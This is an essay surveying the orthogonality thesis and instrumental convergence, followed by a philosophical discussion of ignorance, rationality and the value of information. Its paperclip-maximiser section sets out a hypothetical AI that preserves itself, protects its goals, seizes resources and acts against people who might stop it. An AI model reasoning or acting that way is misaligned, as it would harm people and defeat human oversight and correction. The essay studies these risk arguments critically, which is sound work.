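# Does instrumental rationality require accurate knowledge of one's circumstances? The orthogonality thesis debate

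## The orthogonality thesis and what Bostrom means by intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the thesis its name and usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He kept nearly the same wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

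The thesis has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make such an argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post of the same title, called the thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case. The thesis matters because so many people expect the opposite. Stuart Armstrong defended it at length in *General purpose intelligence* because he found it surprisingly common to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. One of his examples is A. Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent, simply as an agent, must respect the freedom and well-being of others. People who think this way suspect that an agent with a pointless or cruel final goal has missed a fact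 or a step of reasoning, and much of the debate is about whether this must be true.

### Goals, intelligence and rationality

The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent pursues instrumental goals because they help it achieve a final goal. For example, an agent that ultimately wants only paperclips may also want steel, but it will stop wanting steel once it learns of a better material. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their instrumental goals routinely as they learn more.

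John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, remarked that Bostrom's book doesn't seem to define a final goal. He took Bostrom to mean a goal to which everything else the agent does is subordinate. Few people have such a goal, and Bostrom himself doubts that human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, always have a top goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. He means "something like instrumental rationality", or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Philosophers often call an agent instrumentally rational if it chooses its means well, given its goals and beliefs. Bostrom's version requires more because it includes prediction, and predicting well for long requires many true beliefs. Danaher assumes this too, writing that the skill must include an ability to form reasonably true beliefs about the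 surrounding world. Armstrong would have preferred the word "efficiency". He judges an agent by whether it can achieve its goals across a wide range of situations, regardless of how it works internally.

This definition does not refer to the quality of the goals, which is why Bostrom avoids the word "rationality". Some philosophers use it in what he calls a "normatively thicker" sense, so that a fully rational agent must also want sensible things. Danaher gives the example of a person whose great ambition is to count every blade of grass on Earth. A philosopher might well call this person irrational, but an economist, who does not assess motives, would call him as rational as anyone else if he ranks his preferences consistently and acts on them. Bostrom sides with the economist but also requires skill. He borrows from Derek Parfit the case of a man who does not care about any pain that will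 fall on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational and asks readers to grant only that he need not be unintelligent.

Bostrom also chose the word for a practical reason. Predicting what a machine will do requires knowing how well it can plan, and judging whether its aims are reasonable adds little. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the point with an agent powerful enough to build Dyson spheres, structures that would enclose a star to capture its energy. Defining "intelligent" to exclude any agent that wants paperclips would not make this one less powerful.

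Defining intelligence as skill at finding means does not by itself establish the orthogonality thesis. This skill is different from having good ends, but the two could still go together. Skill at prediction might lead to certain beliefs, and those beliefs might lead to motives. Armstrong concedes that philosophers who think there are no moral truths to discover will find the thesis too obvious to need defending.

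### Exceptions to the thesis

Bostrom's "more or less" covers several exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motivations. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is properly connected to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A highly intelligent agent might also be unable to keep some goals for long. If it urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself, it might soon make itself less intelligent. Finally, Bostrom claims only that the combinations are logically possible, not that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal they chose.

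Armstrong is blunter, and writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement, called its Gödel statement, that the system cannot prove. Suppose an agent's goal is to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. If it became that being, it could not prove the statement. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so unwieldy that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult.

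He also drops the idea that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", since it is hard to say what that would mean. His restricted thesis is that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", with those two exclusions. For agents that people could actually build, he argues for a still weaker claim, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". None of these qualifications supports the view that intelligence brings goodness. The exclusions still allow the goal of making paperclips, which is simple and does not refer to anyone's intelligence.

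Armstrong's main argument shows what someone who denies the restricted thesis would have to accept. He starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that pursues whatever reward signal its designer chooses, and does so as well as any agent could. AIXI cannot run on a real computer. But suppose a super-agent like AIXI, with some goal G, tried to design a smaller machine that would pursue G in the real world. If it could succeed, then an efficient real agent with goal G is possible. Someone who denies the restricted thesis must therefore say that for some G the super-agent would fail. They must also say that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail at the same design task, and that it could not even achieve G by its own efforts, however strongly motivated.

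Armstrong notes that these are strong claims, and the last conflicts with the wide range of projects people have organised themselves to carry out. Still, someone who already doubted that an efficient agent could have goal G would also doubt that the super-agent could design one, so the thought experiment mostly shows what else the doubter would have to accept. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build but do not prove it.

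In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong distinguished two ways to deny the thesis. "Incompleteness" is the view that some goals are impossible for any superintelligence people could design, and "convergence" is the view that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis. But anyone who relies on a superintelligence turning out moral whatever its makers did must believe in convergence, which is much harder to defend because it would have to hold even for designers who foresaw it and tried to prevent it.

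### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the thesis is older than its name. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He then suggested that its sole goal might be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. If programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it might turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not set the argument out in steps, but one can assemble it from his two papers:

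1. An agent can be extremely intelligent while its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible.
2. Somebody builds an agent with that goal, or with another goal that leaves out most of what people care about.
3. The agent becomes far better than people at planning and at developing technology.
4. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better by that goal if it survives, keeps the goal, improves its abilities and acquires resources.
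5. The agent sees this and pursues those things without limit, since it values nothing that would hold it back.
6. People occupy resources that the agent could use, and they may try to stop it.
7. The agent therefore acts against people, and it is capable enough to succeed.

Orthogonality supplies step 1. It also answers an objection at step 3, that an agent would outgrow its silly goal as it became so capable. Bostrom supports that answer by arguing for goal stability, on the grounds that an agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them. The thesis gives no reason to think that anyone will build such an agent, or that it will become so powerful. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the other premises that the wider argument for catastrophic risk needs. One is that it is hard to be confident, before releasing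 an AI agent, that it has the values one intended. Another is that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophic for humanity.

Step 4 is Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence. He argues that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest final goal might keep acquiring resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then acquire more resources to keep checking the count, so long as it had nothing better to do. On step 6, Bostrom writes in a note to *The Superintelligent Will* that people might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute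 physical resources".

Philosophers have recently questioned steps 4 and 5. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, accepts orthogonality for the sake of argument and asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He argues that, on existing accounts of promotion, it does not follow that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes nearly every goal. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness.

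Thorstad's example shows that an agent with many values may not pursue something even if it is useful. The paperclip maximiser is stipulated to have only one value, so it has no scruples that could outweigh the money. The example therefore moves the burden back to step 2, and to the question of why anyone should expect to build an agent completely unconcerned with people.

Tarsney uses a formal model to reach a more favourable result about step 4. His agents maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He models ignorance of an agent's final goals by drawing its utilities at random. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in at least some sense. But we often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals, and in those cases we cannot use convergence to predict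 what it will do. Convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worries Bostrom.

### Hume, and what to say if Hume is wrong

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that belief alone cannot move anyone to act. A person who believes that giving to charity is good will give only if she also has a relevant desire, such as a wish to do good. Bostrom compares his thesis with this view because Hume's view would answer what Danaher calls the "motivating belief objection". According to the objection, some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, so a superintelligence is bound to have certain goals. The objection is strongest when made by a moral realist, who holds that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If Hume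 is right, an agent could learn all of those truths and still lack any desire to act on them.

Hume's view is controversial, however, and Bostrom does not want to depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the belief. A paperclip maximiser could be somewhat motivated by a moral truth but want paperclips more. Danaher expects a staunch moral realist to reject this and argue that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override competing desires. A participant in *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, raised a different objection. The participant argued that a motive is strong or weak only relative to other motives, so assuming that desires can always override beliefs means assuming that beliefs motivate weakly, which is practically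 Hume's view.

An agent might also never acquire the motivating beliefs, however intelligent it is. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at getting what one wants, and an agent may be able to do that without any moral knowledge. Danaher compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival and so need not produce minds that reliably form true beliefs. Many philosophers dispute Plantinga's argument, and Danaher adds that people who build AI systems would presumably try to give them true beliefs. But Bostrom needs only the modest claim that a superintelligence may lack true beliefs in the particular domains that matter to us, which Danaher thinks is harder to defeat than the claim that it would never acquire true beliefs. This reply makes the orthogonality thesis depend partly on what an agent can be ignorant of and still get what it wants.

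Bostrom's remaining suggestion is a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires. Danaher finds such a mind hard to imagine. The suggestion also fits poorly with Bostrom's own definition of intelligence, because a system that is good at prediction would seem to contain something that works like a belief about what will happen.

### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a feasible task, at least one possible agent pursues it as a final goal. The strong form is that such an agent need not be complicated or inefficient, or have "weird defects of reflectivity". Pursuing a strange goal would add no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

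Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by supposing that aliens credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out what to do. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for one that produced many. They would still eat, and they would do whatever scientific research the work required. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should answer them any less well. Neither the people nor the agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

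The weak form could be true even if the strong form were false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and that this failure limited its intelligence. Paperclip maximisers would then be possible, but an agent that made paperclips for pay could be far more intelligent because it could notice that they were pointless and still make them. Yudkowsky gives this as an example of what would refute his view.

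The payment story makes a good case that the outward task is the same for both agents. It is weaker evidence that an agent that examined its own goals would keep them, because the hired paperclip-maker has an ordinary reason to make paperclips. Yudkowsky accepts that any special difficulty here would count against the thesis, but replies that mathematical models of self-modifying agents have so far let the designer choose any goal. As of early 2017, those models needed impractical amounts of computing time.

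Neither form is a claim about which goals are likely. Armstrong notes that particular teams with particular aims will build the first advanced AI systems, and he treats the thesis mainly as a warning to those teams that high intelligence will not give a system good goals if they fail to. The reference entry *paperclip maximizer* (2022) describes paperclips as a goal chosen for illustration because nobody is likely to implement it. Bostrom does make one engineering prediction, that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. The orthogonality thesis could still be true if that prediction were wrong.

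Yudkowsky and Bostrom also differ over what an agent with a strange goal may lack. Yudkowsky's strong form does not require the agent to lack any understanding. His paperclip maximiser can predict everything that people will think and say about morality, and it makes paperclips anyway. Bostrom allows that the agent may lack something. He considers the possibility that there are moral facts which motivate anyone who fully comprehends them (an extreme version of what philosophers call moral internalism), and replies that an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and still lack "some faculty required for the full comprehension" of those facts. He then adds, in parentheses, that the shortcoming could be in instrumental rationality itself, since an agent could be extremely intelligent, even superintelligent, "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". His notion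 of instrumental rationality includes skill at prediction, so an agent might fall short in a domain because it does not know the facts or because it reasons badly about them. Bostrom gives no example and does not say which he means.

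## The difference between being ignorant and being irrational

An agent can be badly wrong about its situation and still choose rationally. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home because of a mistaken weather forecast gets wet, but they have not reasoned badly. Most philosophers would therefore say that, for a single choice, instrumental rationality does not require accurate knowledge of one's circumstances. Bostrom may not be able to say this, because his version of instrumental rationality includes skill at prediction.

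### False beliefs and the desires that rest on them

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise*, Hume argued that we use reason only to discover what causes what, and that desires motivate us to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and arithmetic alone would not motivate him. Hume also held that beliefs can be true or false because they represent things. A desire (his word is "passion") represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so it cannot conflict with the facts.

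Hume allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when they choose means that will not work because they are mistaken about causes and effects. Even then, he wrote, the judgement is unreasonable and the desire is not. He might long for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but his longing will stop as soon as someone convinces him that it is not. On his view, a desire that involves no such mistake cannot be criticised as irrational, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

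Hume's account explains why new information changes some of an agent's aims but not others. It does not distinguish between two people who wrongly expect the fruit to be good, when one had every reason to expect this and the other had just watched three people spit it out. Both judge falsely, and Hume's two situations cover them equally, but most of us would call only the second person unreasonable.

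Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams thought it more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. The case for saying he does have a reason is that, if he drinks, his wish for gin and his belief that the stuff is gin explain what he does, just as they would if the belief were true. On Williams's view, a person's reasons depend on what the person wants, but a desire gives no reason for an act if the belief connecting the two is false. Williams judged the man's rationality separately, writing that if he drinks, he is, "relative to his false belief, acting rationally".

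A person can also be ignorant of a reason he has. The man has a reason to put the glass down, because he would want to if he knew what was in it. Williams added that the unknown fact must be fairly closely connected to what the person is doing. If the connection is remote, we say only that he would have a reason if he knew. Williams did not try to say exactly how close the connection must be.

On some theories of reasons, the man does have a reason to drink the petrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a "subjective" theory of this kind, on which people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires if their beliefs about their circumstances were true. On an "objective" version, which goes by his actual circumstances, he has no reason to drink it. But supporters of both theories can agree that his desire, belief and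 action fit together, so neither side has to call him irrational.

### Choosing what one knows is not best

The man with the petrol does not realise that he is ignorant, but the doctor in Jackson's (1991) *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* knows exactly what information she lacks. The doctor, Jill, has to treat John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

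Almost everyone thinks that Jill should give drug A, and some invented numbers show why. Let a complete cure be worth 1, partial relief 0.8 and death −1,000, and treat the relief from A as certain. The expected utilities are:

- Drug A: 0.8
- Drug B or drug C: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1,000) = −499.5

The result hardly depends on the exact values. If a cure is worth 1, relief is worth *r* and death is worth −*D*, drug A does better whenever *r* is greater than (1 − *D*)/2. If death is at least as bad as the cure is good, this is true for any amount of relief.

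Yet Jill knows that A is not the best drug, since whichever of B and C is the cure would be worth 1 and A is worth only 0.8. Her choice of A is still rational, so being rational cannot mean doing whatever is most likely to turn out best. A has no chance of being best, while B and C each have an even chance. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, makes this point by noting that maximising expected value means choosing A, while doing what will most probably have the best actual result does not.

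Many philosophers describe Jill's position by distinguishing two senses of "ought". On the definitions in *Objective or Subjective 'Ought'?* (Hansson 2010), what a person objectively ought to do depends on what is true, and what they subjectively ought to do depends on what they believe. If B is in fact the cure, Jill objectively ought to give B and subjectively ought to give A.

According to the blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the objective "ought" refers to what an ideal observer would advise and hope for. The subjective "ought" refers to the most sensible decision on the available evidence, and someone who departs from it has failed in some way as an agent. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, illustrates both senses with a doctor, Jill, who prescribes a safe drug and later finds out that blood type determines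 which drug is the cure. Jill may say that the right thing would have been to prescribe drug B, because she wants to do better next time. John may say, without contradicting her, that she did the right thing by prescribing the safe drug, because he wants his doctors to be rational.

Some philosophers think that only the objective sense matters when a person is deciding what to do. These objectivists agree that Jill would deserve blame for giving B or C, but they deny that this makes A the drug she ought to give. Kiesewetter replies that their view gives Jill no guidance, since she cannot act on the instruction to give whichever drug is the cure. The view might even mislead her, because she knows that giving A is not what she objectively ought to do, and acting on that judgement would mean risking John's life by giving B or C.

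Mason also rejects objectivism but thinks Jackson's example does not refute it. Fred Feldman discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the right act is the one that would actually be best. Objectivists can also point to advice. If a colleague who knows C is the cure tells Jill that she ought to give C, it would be odd to reply that the colleague is wrong because Jill did not know. Kiesewetter counts cases like this among the most serious challenges to the view that what people ought to do depends on their own perspective.

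### Facts, evidence or beliefs

Objectivists agree that it would be unreasonable for Jill to gamble, so even they do not judge her rationality by the facts alone. A case from John Broome, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip report in *Structural Rationality*, makes it hard to judge rationality that way. Lois does not know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois is not irrational if she eats it. Broome holds that a person's rationality depends only on their state of mind. If so, Lois is as rational as someone with the same state of mind and a safe piece of fish.

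It is harder to choose between an agent's evidence and its beliefs. Suppose that Williams's man drinks from a sealed gin bottle in one version of the story, with no sign that anything is wrong. In another version the drink reeks of petrol, but he ignores the smell and goes on believing that it is gin. The three standards judge the choices as follows:

| Standard | Jill gives drug A | The man drinks, with no warning sign | The man drinks, despite the smell |
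|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The available evidence | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The agent's own beliefs | Right | Right | Right |

The last column is awkward for anyone who judges by a person's actual beliefs. Kiesewetter objects that people could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence. Mason objects that a person's actual beliefs "could be crazy", and prefers to ask what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances. This agent is fairly good at estimating probabilities but not perfect. Perfection would be too much to ask of real people, and a perfectly rational agent would never get into many of the situations that real people do.

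An evidence standard has its own problem, because an agent may be unable to tell what it recommends. Mason discusses Holly Smith's example of a doctor, Harry, who must choose among three treatments without knowing any of the probabilities. He knows only that the worst result of one is losing the use of a foot, and that the other two could leave the patient without the use of a hand. A better-informed colleague tells him that, given the odds, the treatment endangering only the foot is not the best choice. Harry still cannot tell which of the other two is better, so he is in much the same position as Jill. Mason points out that this is a problem only if the best choice depends on more than Harry's own beliefs.

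One response is to recognise two kinds of rationality. Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality (coherence among beliefs and intentions) from substantive rationality (responding properly to reasons). Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue that the two are deeply different, and that the most promising account of the substantive kind refers to the agent's evidence. Broome and some others use "rationality" only for coherence. On either use, an agent that lacks a piece of information and has no evidence of it is not irrational for lacking it.

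### When ignorance is a fault

Judith Jarvis Thomson gives an example of unavoidable ignorance, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). You come home and flip a light switch, and by an extraordinary coincidence this causes a flash of lightning next door that badly burns your neighbour. Thomson holds that you ought not to have flipped the switch. Many people find this hard to accept, because you could not have foreseen the harm.

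Ignorance is easier to criticise when the agent already has the evidence it needs. The man who ignores the smell of petrol is at fault for this reason, even if he is not going against his own judgement. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a baseball fan who believes the Orioles will win today because she overestimates how strongly her evidence supports it. She sees no conflict among her beliefs, and there may be none, but she has still misjudged the evidence.

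An agent may also fail to draw an obvious conclusion from what it knows. Suppose the man knows that the green bottle holds petrol and sees that he is pouring from it, yet still believes he is pouring gin. He has all the facts he needs, but his beliefs are inconsistent, and a moment's thought would show it. Whether such a failure is irrational depends largely on how obvious the conclusion is. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has, in principle, enough information to work out the best move in any position, but people who cannot find it are not being irrational.

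Finally, an agent may neglect to find something out when it could easily do so. If a pharmacist down the corridor could tell Jill which drug is the cure, she would be making a mistake if she prescribed A without asking, even though A is the best of the three drugs on her present evidence. With the numbers above, asking would raise the expected result from 0.8 to 1 (economists call this gain the value of information). We can see the mistake only if we count asking as one of her options. Otherwise an agent could avoid all criticism by never looking at anything. Kiesewetter notes that if ignorance could never affect what people ought to do, nobody would ever be obliged to find anything out.

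### Missing information, missing ability and missing concern

An agent may fall short in some domain because it does not know the facts, because it cannot reason about them, or because it does not care. Suppose that three agents each break a promise:

- One does not know that anybody made the promise. It has missing information.
- Another knows about the promise but cannot work out which of its actions would break it. It has missing ability.
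- The last knows about the promise, can see that it is about to break it, and does not mind. It has missing concern.

An onlooker might not be able to tell the three agents apart, but different things would help them. A reminder might be enough for the agent that lacks information. The agent that lacks ability needs someone to reason for it, or to become better at reasoning. The indifferent agent already knows everything anyone could tell it about the promise.

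Williams takes an example of missing concern from a Henry James story, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen knows the family history, but he hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to join, whatever he wants. Williams doubted that such claims are ever true. We may be right to call an indifferent person selfish, cruel or imprudent, but Williams thought it a "bluff" to call them irrational unless they could reach the missing motive by deliberating from motives they already have.

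Having bad aims is also different from pursuing them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Someone who thinks that people's reasons depend on what is valuable will say that the madman ought not to press the button, but can still agree that pressing it fits his aims and beliefs.

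An agent that does not care about promises has little reason to keep track of them, so it may end up knowing little about them. Moral internalists may go further and argue that an agent unmoved by a moral truth must have failed to understand something, because anyone who fully understood that truth would be moved by it. Williams accepted that a lack of interest sometimes rests on a false belief, but denied that it always must.

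This division helps interpret Bostrom's remark that an agent could be superintelligent without "full instrumental rationality in every domain". Missing ability fits the remark best, since Bostrom defines instrumental rationality as a set of skills. An agent might be a superb engineer and reason poorly about moral questions. Missing information fits less directly, because an agent can lack facts without lacking any skill, though one that predicts badly in some domain will probably have few true beliefs about it. Bostrom cannot mean missing concern, because he says that a man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays could have impeccable instrumental rationality, and this man lacks a concern that nearly everyone has.

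Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser lacks only concern for morality, so teaching it more about it would not help unless moral knowledge could itself motivate the maximiser. The agent in Bostrom's remark, by contrast, might still have moral truths to learn, and an internalist could hope that learning them would change its goals.

### Coherence and skill at prediction

Philosophers often mean something much less demanding by "instrumental rationality" than Bostrom does. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. It is quite hard to be incoherent in this way. For example, a new student who intends to earn a doctorate does not yet have to intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that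 intention later. The entry credits Joseph Raz with observing that opportunities for such incoherence may be very rare.

Whether a person is coherent does not depend on whether their beliefs are true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that we can recognise incoherence without knowing anything about the agent's situation. If someone intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam and does not intend to take it, we can see that something is wrong without knowing their grades. For the same reason, an agent can be badly mistaken and still fully coherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If Ali also believes that he cannot fly, his beliefs conflict. He could remove the conflict by coming to believe that he can fly, but he would then be in much more danger, because he might jump out of a window.

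Bostrom's definition requires more than coherence. An AI that wants only paperclips might be convinced that singing to seawater turns it into paperclips, and so sing to the sea all day. Its goal, beliefs and actions fit together, but it never makes a paperclip. This AI satisfies the account of coherence, but on Bostrom's definition it is not very intelligent, at least about manufacturing.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis relies on the more demanding definition. He expects intelligent agents to seek resources because intelligence helps them see the "true instrumental reasons" for acting. In Williams's terms, the singing AI may have a reason to acquire steel without knowing it. Greater coherence would not reveal that reason; the AI would have to learn how paperclips are actually made. Until it does, Bostrom's prediction that it will seek useful resources may fail.

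A skilled predictor can still be wrong. Jill predicts well when she gives B and C even odds, since nothing she knows favours either. If she had been certain that B was the cure, she would have predicted worse, even if she had turned out to be right. Similarly, we can infer very little about a man's skill at prediction from his drinking one glass of petrol from a gin bottle.

A lasting error is different, because an agent that acts on it will usually keep getting unexpected results, which are evidence that something is wrong. If a bar had served the man petrol a dozen times and he still expected gin, he would be a poor predictor. So would an AI model that still treated a real computer network as a simulation after many signs that it was real. Such errors count against an agent's intelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if every choice it makes is sensible given the error.

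Agents whose surroundings give them no such signs are an exception. If someone controlled everything an agent could observe, even a superb predictor might stay wrong indefinitely. It could still be efficient in Armstrong's sense, which concerns how well an agent would achieve its goals across a wide range of situations, because it might do very well in most of them. In its actual situation, though, it might keep failing until it found out what someone was hiding from it.

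## When a rational agent should find out what it does not know

An agent can often find out what it does not know, but it usually has to give something up to do so. If a pharmacist down the corridor knows which drug is the cure, Jill should obviously ask. If the only pharmacist who knew were a week's journey away, it would be harder to say whether she should go. Decision theorists handle such cases by working out how much the information is worth to the agent, using the agent's own goals and probabilities.

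### What a survey is worth

Suppose a company has to build a factory either in a valley or on a hill. A factory in the valley will make 100 units if the valley stays dry and nothing if it floods. A factory on the hill will make 70 units either way. The company thinks there is a 20% chance of a flood, so it expects:

- Valley: (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 0) = 80
- Hill: 70

With no more information, the company should choose the valley. Suppose a surveyor can find out for certain whether the valley will flood. The company will build there and make 100 units if it will stay dry, or build on the hill and make 70 if it will flood. Before hearing the answer, the company expects (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 70) = 94 units, which is 14 more than it expects without the survey.

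The company should pay up to 14 units for this survey. If the surveyor charges 5 and the company does not hire her, it fails by its own standards, because its goal and its estimate of the risk imply that it would do better to ask. If she charges 20, the company should build in the valley without asking. Its ignorance would not make that decision irrational, even if the valley then flooded.

Real surveyors make mistakes. One who is right 90% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming, would be worth 10.2 units to the company. One who is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the company would build in the valley whatever he told it. Even if he predicted a flood, the chance of one would rise only to 27%, and the hill is the better site only when the chance is above 30%.

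The value of a survey also depends on what the company believes beforehand. For a surveyor who is never wrong, the values are:

| Chance of a flood | Best site without a survey | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Valley | 0 |
| 1% | Valley | 0.7 |
| 20% | Valley | 14 |
| 30% | Either | 21 |
| 60% | Hill | 12 |
| 100% | Hill | 0 |

The survey is worth most when the company cannot choose between the sites, and nothing when the company is already certain.

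### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative, which follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If evidence is free, an agent's expected utility from looking before choosing is at least as high as from choosing at once, and it is higher if the evidence might change the choice. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had earlier proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

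The theorem holds because an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each possible result, whereas one that chooses at once must pick a single act whatever the evidence would have shown. The agent that looks first could still pick the same act every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise the nation's total income. If it can choose the best tax regime for each state separately, the total will be at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country.

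The theorem is about expected results, so gathering information can still turn out badly in a particular case. The surveyor who is right 90% of the time will sometimes predict a flood that never comes, and the company will then build on the hill when it would have done better in the valley.

Good's proof also relies on several assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that checking a fact does not change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to light it, Costello says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

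Another assumption is that the agent expects to learn from the evidence correctly and then choose the act that best serves its own goals. Someone who expects a captor to tamper with his brain so that he will believe the opposite of whatever he sees has good reason not to look. So does a compulsive loser who expects to understand the evidence perfectly and then choose the worst act available.

The proof also assumes that the agent does not treat its own choice as evidence about facts it cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist judges acts by what they are evidence for, so they take only the closed box. Skyrms points out that this person would refuse a free look inside the closed box.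 After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box was empty.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can be harmful even without such an odd predictor. Imagine a clock face with sixty unmarked positions and a single hand, whose position you can judge only to within one either way. You may bet 60 cents on odd or even, and a correct bet returns $1. If the hand is at 53, you learn from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you will bet on even and lose. You would lose in the same way wherever the hand was, so you would do better not to look. The example works only if you cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance has given you, and some philosophers deny that this can happen.

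These cases are unusual. By Good's theorem, a company that turned down a free and reliable flood survey would normally be making a mistake.

### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom uses the same reasoning to predict that intelligent agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. But he does not expect them to want all of it, and he lists several reasons why an agent might prefer to know less.

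The most common reason for a rational agent not to learn something is that learning takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage and processing power. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may also need little knowledge of its own, as when a company trusts its surveyor to understand rivers.

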